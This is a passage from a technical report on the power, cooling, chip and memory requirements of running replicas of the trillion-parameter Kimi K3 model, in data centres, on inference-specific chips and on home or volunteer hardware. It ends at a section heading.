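The DGX B300's fans move about 0.7 cubic meters of air per second, so the air leaves about 17°C warmer than it entered. At the same temperature rise, a 130 kW rack would need 6.4 cubic meters per second, as much as 26 racks of 5 kW each. A room designed for 5 kW racks can't normally deliver that much cold air to one spot.

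The air would also have to pass through thin trays. A GB200 rack has 18 trays of GPUs and 9 of switches, each about 4.4 cm high. If the air passed only through the fronts of these trays, it would have to move at about 11 meters per second, compared with 3.3 in the DGX B300. Resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so fans would need about 11 times as much energy per cubic meter of air. Thin trays have little room for large fans or for the tall metal fins that pass heat to the air.

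Letting the air warm more inside the server would reduce the airflow needed, but only within limits. The DGX B300 accepts intake air of up to 30 °C. If that air warmed by 34 degrees instead of 17, it would reach 64 °C, and the parts at the back of the server would have to operate in air that hot.

A liter of the coolant in Nvidia's racks absorbs over 3,000 times as much heat per degree of warming as a liter of air. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW of heat. Removing that heat with air would take about 11,000 liters of air per second. With coolant that warms by 10 degrees, it takes just under 6 liters per second, which a pipe 5 cm wide can carry.

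### Liquid cooling, step by step

Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, describes the cooling system for Nvidia's Rubin generation. The heat takes the following path:

1. Coolant, a mixture of three parts water and one part propylene glycol, flows through cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks that sit directly on the chips. It enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C.
2. Pipes take the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes through metal into the building's own water, without the two liquids mixing.
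3. The cooled liquid returns to the rack, while the building water carries the heat outside.
4. Outdoors, the water flows through dry coolers, which are large radiators that release the heat into the air. It then goes back to the distribution unit.

Warm coolant saves energy because heat flows by itself only from warmer to cooler places. GIGABYTE's distribution unit can transfer 1,800 kW, enough for seven racks at 240 kW each, using building water only 4 degrees cooler than the coolant sent to the racks. Building water at 41 °C can therefore supply the racks with coolant at 45 °C, and outdoor air can cool the water to 41 °C on all but very hot days. A room that needs air below 30 °C requires refrigeration much more often.

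An Nvidia engineer whom Parker quotes expects refrigeration machines, called chillers, to run for perhaps 1 percent of the year in some climates. Parker also says dry coolers can reduce water use from about 10 million liters per megawatt a year to nearly zero. Nvidia has an interest in these claims, however, and Supermicro's blueprint for Nvidia's racks includes cooling towers, which normally evaporate water to get rid of heat.

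Racks from the Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin, still need some air cooling. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid cooling and 18 kW of air cooling for a GB300 rack, so the air-cooled components alone produce more heat than a typical rack in the Uptime survey. Rubin racks have no fans, but NVIDIA's facility design keeps a separate, cooler air system for support equipment.

A building without a water loop can still host a liquid-cooled rack. Supermicro sells units that move 180 or 240 kW of heat from the coolant of GB200 racks into the room's air. This solves the airflow problem inside the rack, but the building's air conditioning still has to remove all the heat. In an ordinary server room with spare cooling, that might work for one or two racks.

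### Getting electricity into the rack

A data center usually supplies its racks with alternating current. In a GB200 rack, power shelves convert this to direct current at about 50 volts, and a thick metal bar called a bus bar distributes it to the trays. Current is power divided by voltage, so the bar must carry 2,400 amperes to deliver 120 kW at 50 volts.

GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a 54-volt bus bar rated for 5,000 amperes, which can carry 270 kW, only a little more than the rack's highest rating. NVIDIA cools the bar itself with liquid for Vera Rubin.

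A 600 kW rack at 54 volts would need 11,100 amperes, more than two such bars can carry. At 800 volts it would need only 750. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same bar would lose about 1/220 as much. An 800-volt supply also saves room, because most of the equipment in the power shelves can move out of the rack. GIGABYTE's four power shelves take up 12 of the rack's 48 units of height, and at the same ratio a 600 kW rack would need 30 units for shelves alone. In July, Roach (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* that Nvidia had demonstrated 800-volt direct current in its laboratory.

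An older building would need several additions to host a Vera Rubin rack: electrical feeds of about 240 kW to a single spot, coolant pipes and a coolant distribution unit, and dry coolers or cooling towers outside. It wouldn't need 800-volt power, since the rack still converts its incoming power to 54 volts. The rack would also use as much power as about 45 ordinary 5 kW racks, so much of the hall might have to stay empty. According to NVIDIA, Rubin racks fit easily into existing data centers that already have liquid cooling.

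For 600 kW racks, the building would also need central equipment to produce 800-volt direct current, and cables and circuit breakers designed for it. Breakers for direct current are harder to build because the current never drops to zero by itself, as alternating current does many times a second. For most older buildings, building a new hall would probably be simpler than converting the existing one. According to the Russian report, conversion is practically impossible, but that seems too strong for a large site with spare power and water cooling.

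### The air-cooled exception

An eight-GPU B300 server needs none of this. Supermicro's *brochure NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* lists an air-cooled version 8 units high and a liquid-cooled version 4 units high. The DGX B300 is air-cooled and takes up 10 units, less than a quarter of a tall rack. It runs on ordinary 200- to 240-volt alternating current through 12 power supplies, at least 6 of which must work. NVIDIA says that it may be installed in offices, schools and computer rooms, but that installing it in homes may require further evaluation.

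The room still has to remove 14.5 kW of heat, about as much as ten portable electric heaters produce. Many server rooms can remove that much from a single rack. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 39 percent of sites had a rack of 20 kW or more, and 75 percent had one of at least 10 kW. In a room where racks normally get 5 kW each, an operator could put one server in a rack and leave two neighboring racks empty.

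This exception may not last for new hardware. The eight-GPU Rubin server fits 24 kW into 2 rack units of height, and according to 2CRSi it requires liquid cooling. However, B300 servers will remain usable for years, and a later chip could come in a larger, air-cooled server.

### Power for 1, 100 and 10,000 replicas

A facility also needs power for cooling and for losses in its electrical equipment. Operators measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power its computers use. Donnellan and colleagues found an average of 1.52, while new data centers routinely reach 1.3 or lower. The table applies both values to replicas of Kimi K3, each running on one DGX B300.

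| Replicas | Power for the servers | Total at a PUE of 1.3 | Total at a PUE of 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 kW | 19 kW | 22 kW |
| 100 | 1.45 MW | 1.9 MW | 2.2 MW |
| 10,000 | 145 MW | 189 MW | 220 MW |

These are peak figures and exclude shared storage and network equipment. Actual power use is likely to be lower, especially during decode, when the GPUs' arithmetic units are often idle. AMD's eight-chip layout allows one replica to serve at most about 55 agents with 100,000 tokens of context each. At that load, 22 kW comes to 400 watts per agent.

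Older chips need more power to run the same model. The Russian report gives 40 kW for a rack of the H100's generation. If that rack holds four eight-GPU servers, Hyperstack's 32 H100s would also need roughly 40 kW to run one replica.

Newer chips can also need more power per replica. A Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of memory, the same as a B300, so Kimi K3 still takes eight of them, but the server's rated power is two thirds higher. Supermicro's blueprint allots 5 MW to 1,152 Rubin GPUs, which could hold 144 replicas. That is about 35 kW per replica, or 350 MW for 10,000 replicas. NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers up to ten times as much inference per watt as Blackwell, but an operator who wants many loaded replicas and few tokens from each gains little from this.

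### Which buildings can host them

A single replica fits in many ordinary server rooms. The servers for a hundred replicas need 1.45 MW, about half the capacity of a 3 MW data center. Roughly 60 percent of the sites in the Uptime survey have at least 3 MW, though most of that capacity is already in use. An operator could run the hundred replicas on a hundred air-cooled servers spread over a large hall, or on twelve liquid-cooled GB300 racks. The racks need far less floor space, but the building must have suitable pipes and power feeds.

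Ten thousand replicas would fill almost five data centers of 30 MW each, and only 24 percent of the surveyed sites are at least that large. Putting them all in one place takes a very large site built for this kind of load. But replicas don't have to communicate with each other, so an operator could distribute them over a hundred ordinary data centers with 1.45 MW free in each.

Fewer sites can serve the model to customers cheaply than can load it. A replica spread over 64 GPUs in a GB300 rack needs well over 100 kW in one place, and only 13 percent of sites have any rack of even 50 kW. That share will probably rise, since more than half of the operators said they had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the past year. Most of them did so for business software such as databases, though, and much of the new space may still be unsuitable for a 72-GPU rack.

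## Chips designed for inference

The chip counts so far are mostly for GPUs, which can train models as well as run them. Several companies make or plan chips meant mainly for inference. Whether such a chip could reduce the hardware needed for one replica depends mostly on where it stores the weights: in memory on the chip, in HBM as a GPU does, in larger and cheaper memory, or in the wiring of the circuit.

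### Weights in on-chip memory

SRAM is the small memory next to a chip's calculating units. It uses the same kind of transistors as those units and is much faster to read than HBM. But SRAM normally needs six transistors to store one bit, while the DRAM inside HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor. A chip that relies on SRAM alone is therefore very fast but can store little data.

The startup Groq designed its chips, called LPUs, on this principle. The first generation had 230 MB of SRAM per chip, so Kimi K3's 1,561 GB of weights would fill about 6,800 of them. Groq offered the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on its public cloud service in 2025, though even with 4-bit weights that model would fill more than 2,000 of these chips.

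Nvidia signed a licensing deal with Groq the same year, according to CNA's *Cerebras to supply AI systems to cloud computing startup Gimlet Labs*, and then announced a new generation. Nvidia lists each chip with 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB per second of bandwidth, nearly 19 times that of an MI355X. An LPX rack holds 256 of these chips but has only 128 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single B300. Kimi K3 would need about 3,120 chips, or 13 racks. If the chips had to store the weights at 8 bits instead of 4, the number would nearly double.

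Each tray of eight LPUs can also have up to 384 GB of ordinary DRAM, but reading the weights from there would lose the speed advantage that justifies the design. NVIDIA's technical description gives no power rating for the rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) reported that the rack is liquid-cooled and due in the second half of 2026.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. The current version, the WSE-3T, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 43,200 TB per second, according to Cerebras (2026). It is twice as fast as its predecessor, the WSE-3, but has the same amount of memory. Dividing the memory Kimi K3 needs by 44 GB gives 36 wafers of either kind. The older CS-3 system contains one wafer, and the new CS-4 rack contains three.

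### How Kimi K3 would fit on wafers

In practice, Kimi K3 needs more than 36 wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses it to illustrate how Cerebras divides large models, assuming an average request of 256,000 tokens. *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (SnipVote, 2026), which carries AI-written summaries of that post, reports a result of 59 wafers.

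The number fits the model's structure. Each layer takes up about 17 GB, so a wafer has room for two whole layers. At two per wafer, the 69 layers with fixed tables need 35 wafers. If each of the 24 layers with a growing cache gets its own wafer, the total is 59. Each of those 24 wafers then has about 27 GB left for caches, enough for roughly 180 sessions of 256,000 tokens.

The wafers form a pipeline, so the operator needs at least 59 sessions in progress to keep every wafer busy. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, SemiAnalysis, 2026) calls the pipeline the only workable arrangement, because the links between wafers are too slow to spread one layer's experts over several of them.

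According to the same analysis, a CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kW. Twenty racks, enough for 59 wafers, would need about 2.6 MW, nearly 180 times as much as the DGX B300 server that can hold the same model. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a smaller model, needs a minimum of about 20 wafers with a context of one million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. They estimate that the 40-wafer system would cost over $20 million. At that price per wafer, the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would cost about $30 million.

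CNA reports that Cerebras plans to supply the cloud startup Gimlet Labs with about 100 MW of CS-4 hardware over one to two years. Excluding cooling and other overhead, that much power would run about 2,300 wafers, enough for 39 replicas of Kimi K3. The same power could instead run almost 6,900 DGX B300 servers, each holding one replica.

### What the speed is worth

In May, Cerebras (2026) began offering Kimi K2.6 to business customers for trials. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second on a private connection, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud. In August, OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times that of the standard service.

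Both are real services, but at launch they were open only to selected customers. Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026) had argued in June that Cerebras could not serve frontier models to large numbers of users at once. OpenAI's preview shows that wafers can run such a model, but it has too few customers to test that claim.

Part of the speed advantage exists because most GPU services choose large batches over fast answers. The K2.6 test also used a draft model. With that technique, 16 GPUs reached 370 tokens a second on Kimi K3, which has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.6. Chieng gives 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for multi-trillion-parameter models on the new wafers. That would be three to five times the GPU result, compared with "up to 30 times" in the company's announcement of the CS-4. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the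 CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that the company's figure comes from one model, gpt-oss-120b, and from unnamed GPU systems.

The wafer has more than 5,000 times the bandwidth of an MI355X, but the gain in speed is much smaller. At full bandwidth, reading the 137 GB that Kimi K3 needs for one token would take about 3 microseconds. At 1,000 tokens a second without a draft model, each token takes 1,000 microseconds. The 58 hand-overs between wafers take 2 microseconds each, or about 116 in total. Most of the rest must go to calculations that have to happen in order and to moving data across each wafer, so faster memory would barely help.

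Cerebras claims that the CS-4 produces up to ten times as much output per watt as the CS-3. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best, because the CS-4's wafer does twice the work with about twice the power.

### Systems that combine GPUs and SRAM chips

SRAM chips have too little room for many long caches, and GPUs have plenty, so several companies now combine the two. In NVIDIA's design, the GPUs do prefill and hold the KV caches. For each new token, the work then alternates between the two kinds of chip:

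1. The GPUs carry out the attention step of a layer, using the session's cache.
2. They send the result to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs run the experts, whose weights they keep in SRAM, and send the output back.
4. The GPUs start the next layer.

For Kimi K3, the LPUs would need to hold only the routed experts, which take up 1,446 GB. That would still require 12 LPX racks, compared with 13 for all the weights. The remaining 114 GB of weights would fit on a single GPU, though the caches of many sessions would require more GPUs.

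The racks also have to stand close together. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with experts, and each layer requires two hand-overs, so each token involves 184. NVIDIA's example service runs at about 400 tokens a second per user, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds per token. That is less than 14 microseconds per hand-over, including the time for calculations. A draft model would relax this limit somewhat.

NVIDIA claims up to 35 times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack for a two-trillion-parameter model at this speed. The GB200 is an older rack, and GPUs are inefficient at this speed.

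NVIDIA also describes a simpler combination, in which the LPUs run only a draft model and the large model stays entirely on the GPUs. This adds speed without requiring a dozen racks of LPUs, but it doesn't make the replica any smaller.

Cerebras has joint designs with Nvidia and AMD that split prefill and decode between GPUs and Cerebras wafers. The Nvidia design pairs GB300 racks with CS-3 systems, and Cerebras says it will be available in its cloud this year. The GPUs and the wafers each need a full set of weights, so Kimi K3 would take at least eight GPUs in addition to the wafers. AMD expects its version to produce up to five times as many tokens per watt.

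Xie and colleagues point out that all these combinations are less flexible than a GPU fleet. The buyer fixes the ratio of the two kinds of hardware at purchase, while a fleet owner can keep moving GPUs between prefill and decode as demand changes.

### Custom chips with HBM

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators. Like GPUs, these chips keep the weights in HBM, so a replica needs a similar number of them. Activant Capital gives 331.8 TB of HBM for a group of 1,152 of Google's TPU 8i chips, or 288 GB each. A B300 has the same amount, so eight TPU 8i chips would hold Kimi K3. Microsoft's Maia 200 has 216 GB, so eight could hold the weights but would have room for only a few sessions. Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 GB, so a replica would need 16 if the software splits the model by tensor parallelism.

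Inference chips are also in the same range as GPUs for power and speed. Microsoft rates the Maia 200 at 750 watts, compared with up to 1,100 for a B300 GPU. Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs, and Li's central estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3 trillion parameters, so these chips probably already serve trillion-parameter models to the public.

These chips make their owners less dependent on Nvidia, but they don't let a large model run on less hardware.

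### Larger and cheaper memory

For an operator with only a few sessions, HBM is faster than necessary. Kimi K3 reads 137 GB per token for a single session, so generating 15 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed, requires about 2 TB per second of total memory bandwidth. One MI355X has four times that bandwidth, and the model needs eight of them only for their memory capacity. Serving 64 sessions at the same speed would require about 17 TB per second for the weights, roughly what two MI355Xs provide.

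Slower memory with more capacity could therefore hold a replica on fewer chips. Qualcomm announced such a card in 2025, the AI200, with 768 GB of LPDDR, the type of memory used in phones and laptops. Two cards would have 25 GB too little memory to hold Kimi K3's weights, so tensor parallelism would take four. Each would have to read about 0.5 TB per second to give one user 15 tokens per second. Personal computers with a lot of ordinary memory also trade speed for capacity.

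Another approach is to stack DRAM directly on top of the processor, which gives the chip more memory without long connections. Lynley (2026) argues for this design in *Model sizes are exploding*, a post on the blog of the chip startup d-Matrix, and claims it allows more than ten times the memory on a single card. The post doesn't give a capacity in gigabytes or a release date, and d-Matrix has a commercial interest in the idea.

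Cerebras also plans to stack DRAM on its wafers. According to Gear Live, the company says that logic and memory already fill the whole wafer, so more SRAM would mean fewer cores. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) says that the CS-6, which will have the stacked DRAM, will run models in a system about a tenth the size. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave few technical details.

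If the claim holds, Kimi K3 would need about six wafers instead of 59. At the CS-4's power per wafer, they would use about 260 kW, still 18 times as much as a DGX B300. Cerebras hasn't given a date for the CS-6, but the CS-5 comes first, in 2027, so the CS-6 is unlikely before 2028.

### Weights built into the circuit

The Canadian startup Taalas makes chips that can each run only one model. Its factory partner permanently builds the model's weights into the chip as read-only memory. According to Autobound, a separate area of SRAM holds the KV cache and adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior.

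Read-only memory is much more compact than SRAM. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, has 53 billion transistors and holds a model with 8 billion parameters, so it uses fewer than 7 transistors per parameter, even counting those in its other circuits. The Cerebras wafer has 4 trillion transistors and can hold about 83 billion parameters in MXFP4, or 48 transistors per parameter. The comparison favors the HC1 somewhat, because many of its weights have only 3 bits. Taalas acknowledges that this compression reduces the model's quality and plans to use a standard 4-bit format in the next generation.

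Taalas's HC1 chip runs a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at almost 17,000 tokens a second, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, which calls the chip a technology demonstrator. Llama 3.1 8B was still Taalas's main public example when AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026. AMD (2026) intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs.

The second-generation chip, the HC2, is supposed to hold 20 billion parameters, so Kimi K3 would need 139 chips. According to a report quoted on Hacker News, a server with ten HC1 cards uses 2,500 watts. If HC2 cards use the same power, Kimi K3 would need 14 ten-card servers using about 35 kW in total, more than twice as much as a DGX B300. Converge Digest reported that Taalas planned to have a frontier model on the HC2 by winter. That would be a jump from 8 billion parameters to hundreds of billions or more, and would require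 splitting a model across many chips.

The chips become obsolete when the model changes, unless an adapter is enough to handle the change. Converge Digest reports that turning a new model into a chip takes two months, while a commenter on Hacker News thinks six months is the fastest realistic time. Even two months is long in this market, where Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two months after Cerebras began its trials of K2.6. A large model also multiplies the work. Each of the 139 chips would hold different weights, so the factory would have to make 139 versions.

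### Which designs could shrink a replica

The table compares the options for running Kimi K3. The low end of the wafer range comes from simple division, and the high end is the 59-wafer layout. The figures for planned chips are the estimates above.

| Design | Chips per replica | Power | Trillion-parameter model in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 GPU | 8 | 14.5 kW | Yes |
| Groq 3 LPU | about 3,120 | Not published in NVIDIA's description | Only on Groq's first generation |
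| Cerebras CS-4 | 36 to 59 wafers | 1.5 to 2.7 MW | On the CS-3, for selected customers |
| Custom chips with HBM | 8 to 16 | Similar to GPUs | Probably |
| Cerebras CS-6 (planned) | about 6 wafers | about 260 kW | No |
| Taalas HC2 (planned) | 139 | about 35 kW | No |

Running a large model on the fastest chips takes the most hardware per replica, because these chips trade memory capacity for speed. They also need liquid cooling and megawatts of power, so fewer buildings can host a large model on them than on GPUs.

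Cards with large, slower memory are the most likely way to make a replica smaller. Four cards with 768 GB each could replace eight GPUs for someone who needs only a few sessions, and the necessary memory already exists. Commercial operators have less reason to buy them, since serving many users cheaply takes bandwidth as well as capacity. Stacked DRAM could eventually offer both, but probably not for frontier-scale models before 2028, and by then the models may be larger. The weights alone of a model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5.3 TB in MXFP4, enough to fill seven of the 768 GB cards.

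## Running large models outside data centers

Ordinary computer memory is slower than HBM but much cheaper, and a single server can hold more than a terabyte of it. Hobbyists have used such memory to run Kimi K3 at home, and one program runs it on a laptop by reading most of the weights from disk. A model of this size therefore doesn't need a data center, but outside one it runs slowly. (Smaller or distilled models run faster at home, but they are different models.)

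### The speed limit for one session

If reading the weights is the only bottleneck, the limit for one session is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Generating each token with Kimi K3 requires reading 137 GB of weights, as calculated earlier from AMD's list of tensor sizes. The routed experts account for 26 GB of this and everything else for 111 GB. A server that reads 500 GB per second from ordinary memory can therefore produce at most 3.6 tokens a second.

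Those 111 GB are only 7 percent of the model's size but 81 percent of what it reads for a token. Moving them to one or two GPUs and leaving the experts in ordinary memory therefore helps a lot. A token needs both parts of each layer in turn, so the reading times add up:

time per token = expert bytes / ordinary memory bandwidth + other bytes / GPU memory bandwidth

With GPU memory that reads 1.8 TB per second, this comes to 52 + 62 = 114 milliseconds, or almost 9 tokens a second.

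Solid-state disks (SSDs) are far slower than either kind of memory. The table uses 12.8 GB per second, the speed of the SSD in one recent laptop. The last row shows the effect of activating a smaller share of a model's parameters, using Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters at 4 bits each.

| Model and location of the weights | Read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, all in ordinary memory | 137 GB | 3.6 |
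| Kimi K3, experts in ordinary memory, the rest on GPUs | 26 + 111 GB | 8.8 |
| Kimi K3, experts on an SSD, the rest on GPUs | 26 + 111 GB | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3, all on an SSD | 137 GB | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2, all in ordinary memory | 16 GB | 31 |

### A server with one or two GPUs

The most careful work on this set-up used DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters, less than a trillion. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, ran these models on a server with two inexpensive processors and one or two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The models produced 21.5 tokens a second in the original FP8 format and 28 in a 4-bit format.

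*KTransformers* describes an earlier program that reached about 16 tokens a second at 4-bit precision. Wang and colleagues calculate that the program used only about half of its server's memory bandwidth, so real speeds can be well below the limits in the table.

Long prompts need a different method, because they use nearly all the experts and ordinary processors are too slow for that much arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' software therefore runs the experts on the GPU one piece at a time, loading the next piece while the GPU works on the current one. With one gaming GPU, it can process a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds.

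The same approach should work for Kimi K3. The experts for one token take 26 GB, compared with about 20 GB for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, so reading them would take only about a quarter longer. But the GPUs would need room for the other 111 GB, which is more than two RTX 5090s have. At Wang and colleagues' prices of about $3 per GB for ordinary memory and $30 for HBM, holding all the experts would cost around $4,300 instead of $43,000.

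Actual results for Kimi K3 come from hobbyists and are less reliable. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports that one user ran a version with about 2 bits per weight on 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s. It processed prompts at 50 to 70 tokens a second and generated about 4 tokens a second. 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports that another user, with 512 GB of memory and two RTX 6000 cards, got only 0.23 tokens a second. That model was probably too large for the machine's memory and spilled over to disk.

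Even very cheap parts can run a trillion-parameter model. NovaKnown describes a Reddit user's desktop with a small gaming graphics card and 768 GB of Optane, a discontinued type of Intel memory. The computer reportedly ran Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens a second.

Fitting Kimi K3 into less than a terabyte means giving up some accuracy. Unsloth's Kimi K3 guide reports how often several compressed versions rank the same token as most likely to come next as the original does. The 861 GB version matches the original 90 percent of the time and the 594 GB version 79 percent. A different token isn't necessarily wrong, but these figures don't measure how well the compressed models handle long agent tasks. The compression method also matters. Another group's 619 GB version predicted text far worse than Unsloth's smaller one.

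### Linked desktop computers

The CPU and GPU in Apple's Mac Studio share up to 512 GB of memory, so the GPU can use all of it. One such machine can hold a trillion-parameter model. A community benchmark on oMLX lists Kimi K2.6, compressed to about 3 bits per weight, at 19.7 tokens a second with a context of 4,096 tokens.

Kimi K3 needs several machines. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test in which Alex Ziskind linked four Mac Studios, at about $16,000 each. He used an 817 GB version of the model that keeps all the experts. The cluster processed prompts at 238 tokens a second and generated output at 14.7 tokens a second. It took about four hours to build a web application, while a cloud service using GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 took 15 minutes. Both applications worked.

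Because the machines use tensor parallelism, even small delays between them add up. Weinbach (2025) compared two ways of sending data over the same kind of cable in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*. Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens a second with ordinary networking and 25 with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses most of the networking software. Ordinary networking therefore added 160 milliseconds to every token compared with RDMA.

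The cluster in Geerling (2025), *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, was also priced at just under $40,000, though Apple lent it to him. According to daily.dev's summary of his test, the cluster ran trillion-parameter models at more than 30 tokens a second, and such a cluster can have at most four machines. AppleInsider says no network switch exists for these cables, so the machines have to connect directly to each other. Four machines with 512 GB each are enough for Kimi K3 in its original format, but a much larger model would need different hardware.

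### Loading experts from disk

*WARP*, a program from the company SQLite Cloud, runs Kimi K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro. It compresses the parts that every token uses to 27 GB and keeps them in memory. The experts stay on the laptop's SSD at about 3 bits per weight. For each layer, the program does the following:

1. It guesses which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them from the SSD.
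2. The model's own router then makes the actual selection, and the program reads any experts that the guess missed.
3. Recently used experts stay in a small cache, in case a later token needs them.

Each token uses about 17 GB of expert weights, and the SSD reads 12.8 GB per second, so without the cache the laptop could generate at most 0.75 tokens a second. In the developers' own tests, it generated 0.45 to 0.62 tokens a second. The first release generated 0.32 to 0.34, according to a thread on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. With the model on an external drive, each token took about 13 seconds.

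When the developers enlarged the laptop's cache from 17 to 23 GB, speed fell below 0.1 tokens a second because the operating system ran out of memory and began moving data to disk. Using 8 experts per layer instead of 16 raised the speed to 0.89 tokens a second, and the model gave the same continuations on the prompts tested. With 4 experts, the model soon stopped following the prompt.

Processing a prompt is also slow. The developers give a time of 2.8 seconds per image position, and each position passes through the model like a text token. At that rate, a 4,000-token prompt would take about three hours.

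The table lists the results for models with at least a trillion parameters. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Hardware | Model and format | Tokens per second | Price | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 GB memory, two RTX 5090s (0dev) | Kimi K3, about 2 bits | about 4 | – | – |
| 768 GB Optane, one RTX 3060 (NovaKnown) | Kimi K2.5, compressed | about 4 | – | – |
| One Mac Studio (oMLX) | Kimi K2.6, about 3 bits | 19.7 | about $16,000 | 4,096 |
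| Mac Studio cluster (Weinbach) | Kimi K2 | 25 | $40,000 | – |
| Four Mac Studios (MindStudio) | Kimi K3, 817 GB | 14.7 | about $64,000 | – |
| 64 GB MacBook Pro (WARP) | Kimi K3, about 3 bits | 0.45 to 0.62 | – | up to 4,096 |

### Sharing a model across the internet

People with small machines can also pool them into a pipeline, with each machine holding a few consecutive layers of the model. Petals, an early system, let volunteers jointly run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Petals had no overall plan for assigning layers and requests to machines, so the slowest participants often slowed the whole system.

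Parallax, a system that splits a model's layers across a chain of machines, keeps each chain within one region and as short as possible, because sending data between machines can take much longer than the calculations. For each request, it looks for the fastest chain, using measurements that the machines update every second or two. On volunteer machines, it produced on average 1.58 times as much output as earlier systems and cut delay by a factor of 1.66. These tests used models with at most tens of billions of parameters.

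Each layer of Kimi K3 takes up about 17 GB, so a gaming card with 32 GB can hold only one. Running the model would therefore take a chain of 93 cards with 92 hand-overs. At 11 milliseconds per hand-over, the figure calculated earlier for a good internet line, the chain would produce roughly one token a second. If each hand-over took 100 milliseconds, as it might between continents, a token would take more than nine seconds.

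Compressing the model shortens the chain. With Unsloth's 594 GB version, each card could hold about four layers, and 24 cards could produce up to 4 tokens a second. Four volunteers with 512 GB machines would need only three hand-overs, and memory speed would matter more than their internet connections.

Like any pipeline, the chain can work on many sessions at once, and bandwidth then becomes the limit. Kimi K3 requires sending up to 129 KB per token over each link, or up to about 13 GB for a 100,000-token prompt. Sending 13 GB takes less than two minutes at 1 gigabit per second but 17 minutes at 100 megabits per second, a more typical upload speed for a home. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents a system called BloomBee that reduces this traffic, partly through lossless compression.

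Long chains also break often. If volunteers stay connected for a day on average, a chain of 93 machines loses one about every 15 minutes. Each loss erases the KV cache for that machine's layer, which every session on the chain needs. The replacement has to load 17 GB of weights, unless it already holds that layer, and then rebuild the cache from the earlier tokens. *Go With The Flow* (2025) criticizes SWARM, the training method on which Petals is based, for a similar problem in training, where a machine that stops responding can force the whole pipeline to redo its work. A volunteer network therefore needs several machines for each layer, so one dependable replica takes much more hardware than the 93-card minimum.

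### Compared with an eight-GPU node

Openzeka (2026), a Turkish company that sells Nvidia hardware, tested Kimi K3 on a DGX B300. A single session got 101 tokens a second, or 188 with a draft model. With 64 sessions, each got about 27 tokens a second, for a total of 1,759. At that load, using the draft model cut the total to 717. The prompts and answers had only 128 tokens each, so the results somewhat overstate the speed that agents with long contexts would get.

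SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for a B300, or about $430 to $580 a day for eight GPUs. The table compares this with the cost of the Mac cluster, which assumes nonstop use for three years and excludes electricity.

| Set-up | Tokens generated per day | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s, 64 sessions | 152 million | $3 to $4 |
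| Eight B300s, one session | 8.7 million | $50 to $66 |
| Four Mac Studios, one session | 1.3 million | $46 |
| Server with two RTX 5090s, one session | 0.35 million | – |
| MacBook Pro, one session | 0.05 million | – |

For a single session, the Mac cluster costs about as much per token as the GPU node but runs at a seventh of the speed. With 64 sessions, the node generates 120 times as many tokens as the cluster at less than a tenth of the cost per token.

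SemiAnalysis itself gives a much lower cost of $0.10 per million tokens, but that figure includes prompt tokens, which make up most of an agent's traffic. With prompt tokens included, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) finds that each GPU in a GB300 rack processes only about a third more tokens than one in a B300 server. A single server therefore provides most of the rack's advantage over home machines.

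### One patient agent or many fast ones

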